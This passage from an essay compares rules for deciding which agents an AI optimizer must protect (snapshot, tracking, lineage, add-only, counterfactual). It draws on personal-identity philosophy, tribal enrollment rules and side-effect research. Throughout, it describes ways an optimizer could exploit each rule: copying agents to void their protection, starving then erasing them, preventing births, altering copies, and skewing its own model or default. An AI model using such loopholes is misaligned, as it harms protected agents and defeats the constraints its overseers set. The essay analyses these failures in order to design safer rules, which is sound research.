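Suppose the list contains every human alive on launch day, and R includes being someone's child. Practically every later baby then has a listed parent or grandparent, so the rule covers practically the same humans as a tracking rule. A child conceived from frozen sperm and eggs whose donors both died before launch day would be an exception. The two rules still differ over software agents, and they differ over humans too if the original list leaves some people out.

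R is much harder to specify for software that can split and merge. Counterpart operators can require that some or all of A's counterparts be safe, but someone first has to decide what counts as a counterpart. Philosophers of personal identity have proposed several answers.

### Three accounts of splitting

Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that an earlier thing survives as its closest continuer. This is the later thing that grew out of it and resembles it closely enough, provided that nothing else does so equally well. If two copies, A1 and A2, have equal claims to be A, then A has ended, and a lineage rule based on Nozick's relation protects neither copy.

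Critics such as Bernard Williams and Harold Noonan object that whether A1 is A should depend only on A and A1, not on whether someone has started a second copy elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a strange result of any view on which branching ends a person. You would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of your brain and destroyed the other, but you would die if they transplanted both halves into different heads.

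Nozick replied that we already judge some cases this way. He imagined that a few members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, fled to Istanbul and kept meeting there, believing the others were dead. They would be the Vienna Circle, but if a larger part of the group had also kept meeting in America, that part would be the Circle instead, even though nothing in Istanbul was different. This is convincing for a club, but less so for a person. The tie rule is a dangerous basis for protection because an optimizer can end A's protection by copying A exactly. In the server example, the optimizer may read a protected agent's memory but may not write to it. If A had agreed to the split, the optimizer could replace A with two equal copies and then overwrite both, raising its best score from 70 to 80.

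Derek Parfit accepted that A is not identical to either copy but denied that this matters. He thought we have reason to care instead about psychological continuity, a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions in which later states depend on earlier ones. The chain can run from A to both A1 and A2, so a rule based on psychological continuity protects both.

One objection is that people care about their own survival, not the survival of someone connected to them. Parfit replies by returning to the brain transplant case. Someone about to have one half transplanted has no evident reason to want the other half destroyed, even if destroying it would keep that person in existence. This seems right for a protective rule, since A2's existence does not make breaking into A1 any less harmful.

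A rule based on continuity must also specify which causes of continuity count. Sydney Shoemaker thinks a person could survive having all their mental states transferred to another brain, while Peter Unger denies it. A developer more or less has to side with Shoemaker, because moving a program to a new machine is a transfer of this kind. On Unger's view, a software agent might lose its protection the first time its host replaced a server.

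David Lewis tried to preserve identity through a split that leaves two survivors. He argued in 1976 that if A is going to split, two persons share A's body beforehand, like two roads that run together for a stretch and then fork. On his view, A1 and A2 were both present at time 0 and the list "A, B, C" named four agents, so even a snapshot rule would cover both copies.

The problem is that the number of agents on launch day then depends on what happens later. If someone makes a thousand copies of A in 2040, there were already a thousand agents on launch day, although everybody saw one. Lewis answered that we can count agents by what they share at the time, just as someone crossing a stretch where two roads overlap has only one road to cross. That deals with the counting, but nobody reading such a list on launch day could know whom it covered.

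The three accounts disagree in a similar way about the merger of B and C into M. M cannot be identical to both B and C, so Nozick's relation requires comparing predecessors too. If M took equally from both, there is another tie.

| Relation | A1 and A2 | M | The actor deletes A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Neither has protection | Protection only if M is clearly closer to B or to C | Permitted |
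| Psychological continuity (Parfit) | Both have protection | Protection, if M keeps enough of either | Violation |
| Shared body before the split (Lewis) | Both have protection as original agents | Protection, as two agents who now share one body | Violation against an original agent |

On Lewis's view, deleting M would kill two agents. None of the accounts covers D unless R also includes having been made by a listed agent.

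As with counterparts, the drafter has to decide whether R can hold through intermediate steps. The encyclopedia gives the example of an old woman who remembers her career as a lawyer but has forgotten a library fine she paid as a student. As a lawyer, she still remembered the fine. The old woman keeps the student's protection if a chain of memories is enough, but loses it if R requires a direct memory.

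### Membership by descent and by blood fraction

Native American tribes have long experience with this choice. Many start from a base roll, a list of members drawn up on a particular date. Some use lineal descent, which allows anyone who can trace their ancestry to a person on the roll to join. Others require a minimum "blood quantum", the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from the tribe. Gabriel Galanda, a lawyer whom Kraker interviewed for NPR in 2022, estimated that about 70% of tribes have such a requirement. *Blood quantum, lineal descent and beyond* (Mabie, 2026) explains that enrollment determines who can vote in tribal elections and who is eligible for certain health services and scholarships.

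A child's fraction is the average of its parents' fractions:

q(child) = ( q(mother) + q(father) ) / 2

If a member with a fraction of 1 has children with an outsider, and each later generation does the same, the children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren have fractions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A one-quarter rule admits the grandchildren but not the great-grandchildren. In Ampers' *Red Lake welcomes 1212 new citizens after blood quantum rule change*, Sam Strong, secretary of the Red Lake Nation in Minnesota, compares this to a cliff. About 85% of Red Lake's members had fractions between a quarter and a half, so their children with outsiders would fall below a quarter.

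Marrying out has the opposite effect under lineal descent. If 100 members pair off with one another and each couple has two children, the next generation has 100 members. If each member instead has two children with an outsider, the next generation has 200.

The best figures come from the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, which consists of six bands and is separate from Red Lake. Its constitution starts with a membership roll dated 14 April 1941. It admits members' children born before July 1961 by descent, but requires anyone born later to have one-quarter Minnesota Chippewa blood. As a result, one full sibling can qualify for membership while another does not.

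The tribe commissioned projections of its membership under five rules from MartinRogers and Gillaspy (2014), in *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Population Projections Methodology Report*.

| Rule | Starting membership | Projected membership, 2098 |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter Minnesota Chippewa blood | 41,110 | 8,993 |
| One-quarter, counting all Chippewa blood | 41,110 to 58,438 | 10,625 to 19,934 |
| One-quarter, counting blood from any recognised tribe | 41,110 to 58,438 | 12,141 to 20,063 |
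| One-eighth Minnesota Chippewa blood | 41,110 to 65,432 | 42,663 to 53,781 |
| Lineal descent from the 1941 roll | 63,033 | 122,449 to 205,356 (in 2100) |

For the rules in the middle of the table, the range depends on how many newly eligible people would enroll. For lineal descent, it depends on birth rates.

The projections for the blood rules are based on 2.54 children per woman, falling to about 2.3 by 2063. From a survey of 785 members, MartinRogers and Gillaspy estimated that 48.6% of the children of women in the tribe have the quarter blood required for membership. That leaves about 1.2 eligible children per woman, but a stable population needs about 2.1. By late in the century, nearly half of the members would be 65 or older.

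The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Keeping the 48.6% constant probably understates the decline, since further marriages with outsiders should lower that percentage. But the blood projections appear to leave out children whose only parent in the tribe is their father. The lineal projection includes such children by assuming that 56% of the men marry women of other races, so some of the gap between the two rules comes from the method. The one-eighth figure is the hardest to believe, because the projected membership grows after 2058 even though, by the same survey, only about 66% of children would qualify, which means no more than 1.7 qualifying children per woman.

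### Votes to change the rule

In the tribe's July 2022 advisory vote, 64% of voters wanted to drop the blood requirement and 57% wanted each band to set its own rule, according to MPR News' *Chippewa Tribe members vote to eliminate blood quantum* (2022). Some opponents worried about scarce housing, and others expected smaller payments from casino revenue if more people shared it.

A binding change requires an election run by the federal government. According to the minutes of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Special Meeting* (2024), the committee had requested an election about 18 months earlier to let the tribe count all Chippewa blood, but the Bureau of Indian Affairs had delayed it.

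The Leech Lake band proposed a quicker route, striking the word "Tribe" from an ordinance. The constitution requires "Minnesota Chippewa Indian blood", but the ordinance called for "Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Indian blood". Without "Tribe", a band could count Red Lake ancestors. The band's representative called this the plain meaning of the constitution, though that is less clear because the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's enrollment ordinance had defined both phrases as blood from the six bands. The head of the Mille Lacs band objected that new Leech Lake members would eventually enlarge the other bands too, as people from different bands had children together. The change passed by nine votes to two in January 2025, according to the minutes of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Regular Meeting* (2025).

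That left the constitution unchanged. A binding election needs a turnout of 30%, and in July 2025 the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's committee resolved to count 30% of registered voters, not of all adults entitled to register. This could determine whether an election meets the threshold. According to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe citizens vote to remove blood requirement for membership*, there were roughly 32,500 eligible voters. Thirty percent of that is 9,750, but only about 7,800 people voted in 2022.

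Other tribes have kept their rules. In October 2026, the legislature of the Crow Tribe in Montana rejected a bill to widen eligibility for enrollment after nearly two hours of debate (Mabie 2026, *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment*).

Officials can also change the base list and leave the rule alone. The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *1941 Base Roll correction ¼ or more to 4/4*, a draft resolution from 2020, would have recorded everyone on the 1941 roll with at least a quarter Chippewa blood as full-blood. If a woman's recorded fraction rose from 1/2 to 1, a grandchild with no other Chippewa ancestors would go from 1/8 to 1/4 and could enroll. The draft cites a 2019 resolution that restored full-blood status to 1,089 people who had received land allotments. The tribe had good reason to revise these fractions, because federal agents had assigned many of them arbitrarily. But a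 developer should notice that whoever keeps the records for a lineage rule can admit or exclude whole families without amending the rule.

### The Freedmen and the Dawes Rolls

A rule that protects descendants also carries forward any omissions from the original list. Five tribes now based in Oklahoma once practised slavery, which ended under treaties they signed with the United States in 1866. The Muscogee (Creek) treaty gave citizenship to the people the tribe had enslaved, known as the Freedmen. Around 1900, federal officials compiled the Dawes Rolls, which listed Freedmen separately from tribal members "by blood". Brewer of the Associated Press recounts that in 1979 the Muscogee Nation adopted a constitution that limited citizenship to descendants of people on the by-blood roll.

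The rule required lineal descent, with no minimum fraction of ancestry, and it still excluded people whose ancestors had been citizens. Each omission from a roll also excludes more people over time. If one person is missing, and that person and every descendant each have two children with outsiders, the rule wrongly excludes eight great-grandchildren.

Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, both descendants of Muscogee Freedmen, sued after the citizenship board rejected their applications. They won in a tribal court in 2023, and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court upheld the result in *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson and Kennedy* (2025). It held that the treaty overrides the 1979 restriction, so an ancestor on either roll is enough for citizenship. The court refused a rehearing that August, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Creek Nation court affirms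 Freedmen citizenship, denies rehearing* (2025). NonDoc's *Muscogee Freedmen* notes that the court did not interpret other provisions containing the words "by blood", which may lead to further cases.

The Cherokee Nation reached the same position earlier. Its voters amended the constitution in 2007 to require citizens to have an ancestor listed by blood, which removed about 2,800 Freedmen descendants from citizenship. A federal court ruled for the descendants in 2017, and in 2021 the Cherokee Supreme Court struck the words "by blood" from the nation's laws. OPB (2023) describes the Cherokee Freedmen as having full citizenship.

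The excluded families in both nations could rely on an 1866 treaty. An agent that a developer overlooked could similarly rely on a stored description of who should be on the list.

### Dividing by heads or by family lines

A further advantage of a lineage rule is that it lets agents divide shared goods by line. Lawyers call an equal division among individuals per capita ("by heads") and a division by family line per stirpes ("by roots"). If Ruth's will divides her $1.2 million per stirpes, her daughter's only child, Grace, gets $600,000, and her son's children, Ella and Finn, get $300,000 each. If the daughter had another child, that child would share Grace's half, so the daughter's family could no longer increase its total by having more children.

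The same arithmetic applies to copying. Take the four agents that divide 100 units of land, one of which makes six copies of itself.

| Who receives land | Per capita | Per stirpes |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent before the copying | 25 | 25 |
| The copier's whole line afterwards | 70 | 25 |
| Each of the seven agents in that line | 10 | 3.6 |
| Each of the other three agents | 10 | 25 |

Per stirpes division gives each of k lines a 1/k share, however many members the line has, so a line can't increase its share by copying its members. The proposal that copies share one vote works the same way.

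Giving each line an equal share leaves individuals in large lines with less than those in small ones. In 2013 the White Earth band had 18,746 members and Grand Portage had 1,113. If the six bands divided a sum equally and each split its share evenly among its members, a person from Grand Portage would get nearly 17 times as much as one from White Earth. The tribe argued for years over how to distribute a court award from 1999. Deschampe, testifying for the tribe before a Senate committee, supported a compromise that included payments to each member, which gave the larger bands more.

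A right not to be killed can't be divided into sevenths the way land or money can. If the copier's line shared one such right, the actor could presumably delete six of the seven, as long as one survived. If each copy has the full right, all seven are safe, but copying is again a way to produce something valuable. In the server example, where every agent's boundary encloses 10 units, six copies of A would enclose another 60 and cut the optimizer's best score from 70 to 10.

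One could protect each copy from being killed but give the line as a whole a fixed 10 units of memory. The seven copies would then have about 1.4 units each. If that is too little to run on, most of them will stop, although nobody has crossed their boundaries.

### What an optimizer can still exploit

A lineage rule doesn't protect agents that descend from no protected agent. An optimizer that wants unprotected workers will build new minds from scratch instead of copying A. It could also train a new mind on records of A's work, and the drafter would have to decide whether that mind is A's descendant. If any causal influence counts as descent, nearly every new mind might qualify, since developers train AI systems on what people have written.

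Mergers can extend protection to outsiders or remove it from insiders. If any trace of B is enough for an agent to inherit B's protection, someone could, with B's consent, merge a small part of a copy of B into each of a thousand new agents, and all thousand would be protected. Requiring a minimum fraction of B prevents this, but it means B can lose its protection by merging. If the minimum is one quarter, an agent formed by merging B in equal parts with four outsiders is only one-fifth B, so it has no protection.

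Division by line also fails to protect an agent from its own copies. If someone copies A six times without A's consent, A's land falls from 25 units to 3.6, and A holds only one-seventh of its line's vote. The copies could be altered to always vote as the optimizer wishes. They would still count as members of the line, because they descend from A as directly as faithful copies would, and they could outvote A on everything the line decides.

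A developer could respond by requiring descendants to resemble the original. That would exclude the altered copies, but it would also exclude an honest copy that had changed its mind over 20 years, much as a minimum blood fraction for tribal membership excludes a great-grandchild who grew up in the tribe.

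## Protection that is never withdrawn, or that depends on who would have existed

A copy that changed its mind over 20 years would keep its protection under a rule that never removes anyone. An add-only rule of this kind protects everyone who has been an agent at any time since the rule took effect:

P_t = A_0 ∪ A_1 ∪ … ∪ A_t

The symbol ∪ combines sets. In temporal logic, this is the tracking rule with a second "always" inside it:

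G ∀x (Agent(x) → G Prot(x))

Under the add-only rule, anyone who is an agent at any time is protected from then on. The list of protected agents always includes both A_0 and A_t, so the rule forbids everything that the snapshot and tracking rules forbid. Unlike the class in a class gift, the list never closes to newcomers.

### Gains that the add-only rule removes

The add-only rule stops the optimizer from depriving A1 of computing time and then erasing its file, because A1 stays on the list after it loses the computing time. In the server example, making A fail the membership test therefore leaves the optimizer's best score at 70 instead of raising it to 80. If officials adopt a stricter test in 2050, nobody who passed the old one loses protection.

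Newcomers such as D are protected from the moment they start to exist. The rule also works better than the tracking rule when someone checks an action only against the population it leaves behind. Deleting every agent passes that check under the tracking rule but fails it under this one, because the deleted agents stay on the list.

### The price of permanent membership

The optimizer now has a stronger reason to prevent births. Suppose it expects to use the server for 100 years and scores one point a year per unit of memory it controls. D would run for 20 years and occupy 10 units. Under the tracking reading, the optimizer loses 200 points by starting D. If the add-only rule reserves D's memory even after D has stopped, it loses 1,000. If D's work is worth 15 points a year, or 300 in all, starting D is worthwhile under the tracking reading but not under the add-only rule.

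A drafter could release most of an ended agent's memory and protect only its stored file. That reduces what the optimizer loses from each birth, but it also restores part of what the optimizer gains by starving an agent.

A rule that requires more than leaving agents alone causes problems once agents have ended or merged. If every member's boundary must be intact, the first natural death violates the rule permanently. davidad's night watchman scores a plan by its worst-off citizen. If a dead citizen stays on the list and counts as having no access to natural resources, her score may be the lowest whatever the watchman does. All plans then tie, and the watchman has no reason to protect the living. Similarly, if opening B's old memory store requires B's consent, nobody can ever open it after B and C have merged, not even M, because B can no longer consent.

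If an official wrongly certifies a simple script as an agent, no one can correct the mistake, so the script also keeps its 10 units permanently. A hostile user could exploit this permanence even if officials made no mistakes. With A, B and C on the server, 70 units are free. The user could run seven programs, each just long enough to pass the test, and they would take up all 70 units permanently. Under a tracking rule, each program would count only while it ran.

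The drafter could allow the removal only of members that never qualified, not those that stopped qualifying. But then the optimizer would gain from arguing that A never qualified, and by then A might be a stored file that can't reply. An independent body could decide such cases, provided the optimizer didn't control the records.

### A list based on a default history

The add-only rule removes the reward for pushing agents off the list but not the reward for keeping them from joining it. A counterfactual rule is meant to remove both by protecting whoever would have existed if the optimizer had followed a harmless default policy. If D would have started up under that policy, the optimizer must leave D's 10 units of memory alone even if D never starts, so it gains no memory by preventing D from starting.

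The model for this rule is a design that Everitt and colleagues call a counterfactual reward function, one of several they examine for stopping agents from tampering with their goals. It uses two histories:

1. In the actual history, the agent chooses its actions and the world reaches state S_t.
2. In an imagined history, a fixed policy called π_safe chooses the actions. The agent predicts which reward function, Θ̃_t, its users would then have given it.
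3. The agent's reward is R(S_t; Θ̃_t), which scores the actual state by the imagined reward function.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, suppose π_safe walks to the user and stays there. The user would then have corrected the mistaken reward for rocks. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict this, so it collects diamonds.

If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the imagined one. But the design requires causal mechanisms that the agent can learn and that work the same way in both histories, and the calculation can require a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a correction from its users if they wouldn't have made it under π_safe.

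That last drawback is worse for a list of agents. If the optimizer starts a program, E, that nobody would have started by default, E has no protection, so the optimizer can create agents and mistreat them, as it can under a snapshot rule.

### Three baselines and whom they leave out

Researchers who study side effects also have to choose a default. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for moving the world away from a baseline state. At each step, the agent receives

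r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β weights the penalty. One choice of d is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds and scaled performance so that 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour each test was designed to reveal.

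- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so with two of the three deviation measures the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. By default the vase would have broken, so with several versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back.
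- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Agents with this baseline did well on both tests. But if an agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, with the agent inactive, and compare the results.

Each baseline corresponds to a way of choosing the protected set. Let A_t^(k) be the agents that would exist at time t if the system had done nothing since time k.

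| Baseline | Protected set | Known failure | Failure about who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A_0 | Blocks natural change | Newborns have no protection, and a penalty for changing the population would reward preventing births |
| Inaction | A_t^(0) | Undoes the agent's own good effects | People whose lives the system saved have no protection |
| Stepwise inaction | A_t^(t−1) | Misses delayed harm | Agents that the system starved at an earlier step have no protection |

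Suppose a medical system cures Mara of a disease that would have killed her by spring. From spring onwards, the inaction baseline leaves her off the list of protected agents. A prohibition on harming listed agents would not stop the system from harming her, and a penalty for departing from the baseline would even give it a reason to. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing an old change may cause severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. Mara, for example, might have had children since her cure, and they would be off the list too.

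The stepwise baseline lets the optimizer starve A1 and then erase its file, because by the time of the erasure, doing nothing would leave only a file, not an agent. Projecting forward at the first step would show that A1 was going to stop being an agent. But once the optimizer has taken that step, the stored file is the new default, and the optimizer has no reason to restart A1.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The stepwise baseline wouldn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If a system runs a hospital's ventilators and its default is to switch itself off, the patients who depend on it would soon die under that default and so be missing from the list. A better default might be ordinary competent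 care, but someone would have to specify what that involves.

### Baselines in recent work

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it so that the agent is never penalized for doing nothing, or more than once for a single action.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an AI assistant reduces a bystander's influence over the future. Its baseline is a reference policy, such as acting at random, instead of inaction. Assistants trained to help one user reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions.

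A drafter should fix the reference policy in advance because so much depends on it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insuring each of an AI agent's actions separately, with a price based on the risk the action adds compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default beforehand, so the operator can't pick a convenient one after seeing the price. Without a similar safeguard, an optimizer under a counterfactual rule could pick a default under which an inconvenient agent would never have existed. Chen acknowledges that operators might still evade the charge by relabelling actions or working through proxy agents, unless the contract's terms prevent it.

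Yang and colleagues can compare the two histories because the same bystander appears in both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares the result of deploying a system with the expected value, by the designer's preferences, of never deploying it. A worse result counts as detrimental, and how catastrophic it is depends on how far it falls towards the value of a simple course of events unrelated to those preferences. This comparison doesn't require matching individuals, so it works even if the population changes, but a large gain for some people can offset harm to others, which a boundary constraint is supposed to prevent.

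Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid a baseline by having the system increase a total of human power that gives most weight to the least powerful:

Aggregate power = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

I_h is the power of person h in bits, so someone who can choose any of eight goals and be sure of attaining it has 3 bits. The parameter ξ affects how strongly the aggregate power favours the weak. Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given. If the system could change that set, the formula would reward preventing births, because each extra person adds to the sum and so lowers the aggregate power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2, and a third person with 3 bits lowers it to about 1.4.

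### When the default leads to different births

Suppose an AI system starts setting the shifts at a factory in 2029. The default policy is to keep the old timetable. Three couples who work there would have different children under the AI's timetable than under the old one.

| Couple | Child under the old timetable | Child under the new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lena | Theo |
| Second | Max | None |
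| Third | None | Ivy |

The system adopts the new timetable. In 2040, the counterfactual rule protects Lena and Max, who don't exist, but not Theo and Ivy, who do. Both histories have two children, so comparing totals would show no difference.

Much smaller changes can have the same effect. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger could affect the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, producing a genetically different person. After a century or so, the counterfactual list, much like a snapshot list, might include hardly anyone then alive.

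The definition of harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) doesn't help here because, like the non-identity argument, it compares how well off the same person is in two histories, and Theo and Ivy each exist in only one. Naiff and Goel suggest that a measure of impact should count only predictable effects. That is sensible for deciding whether a new timetable has a large impact, but nobody in 2029 could predict which children would be born under either timetable.

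The drafter could instead match children by their parents. Theo would take Lena's place, but Ivy would have no protection because her parents would have had no children in the default history. Matching by number would cover both children here, but if the new timetable led to three births, one child would be unmatched, and nothing in the default history would determine which.

Even the number of matches is uncertain. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains that a medical trial can show the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but not how the two possible outcomes are related within individuals, so researchers can only calculate bounds. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of couples have a child under the old timetable and 60% under the new one. The share who would have a child under both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. So among couples who have a child under the new timetable, between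 one-sixth and five-sixths would also have had one under the old timetable.

Since nobody can observe the default history, the answer depends on a model of the world, probably the AI system's own. Naiff and Goel warn that such a system has an incentive to alter its model so that its impact looks small. An optimizer under the counterfactual rule could similarly gain from flooding a farm if its model came to predict that the farm would have been empty by now.

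Matching is easier for some software. If a company would have started D from the same stored file in both histories, the file identifies D in each. For everyone else, the drafter could use the default history only to choose the membership test, so that the rule protects whoever exists now and passes the test that would have been in force by default. This rule covers Theo and Ivy. The optimizer gains nothing by getting the test changed, but it can still gain by preventing births or making agents fail the unchanged test.

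### The five rules compared

The table assumes that each rule is a strict prohibition, and that the counterfactual rule uses the default history for the whole list.

| Rule | Birth | Death | Copying | Merger | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The newcomer has no protection | The name stays on the list, usually with nothing left to protect | No verdict until someone decides which copies count as the original | No verdict until someone decides whom the merged agent continues | The optimizer can create unprotected agents or wait for listed ones to die |
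| Tracking | The newcomer has protection | Protection ends | Both copies have protection | The merged agent has protection as one agent | The optimizer can prevent births or make agents fail the test |
| Lineage | The newcomer has protection if it descends from a listed agent | Protection ends, but descendants keep theirs | Both copies have protection on Parfit's account, neither on Nozick's | Depends on how much of a listed agent remains | The optimizer can build minds from scratch or alter copies |
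| Add-only | The newcomer has permanent protection | Protection continues for whatever remains | Both copies have permanent protection | The merged agent has protection, and its predecessors stay on the list | The optimizer gains more by preventing births, and others can fill the list with short-lived agents |
| Counterfactual | The newcomer has protection only if it would have existed by default | Protection lasts until the agent would have died by default | A copy has protection only if it would have existed by default | The merged agent has protection only if it would have existed by default | The optimizer can create agents outside the default history or distort the forecast |
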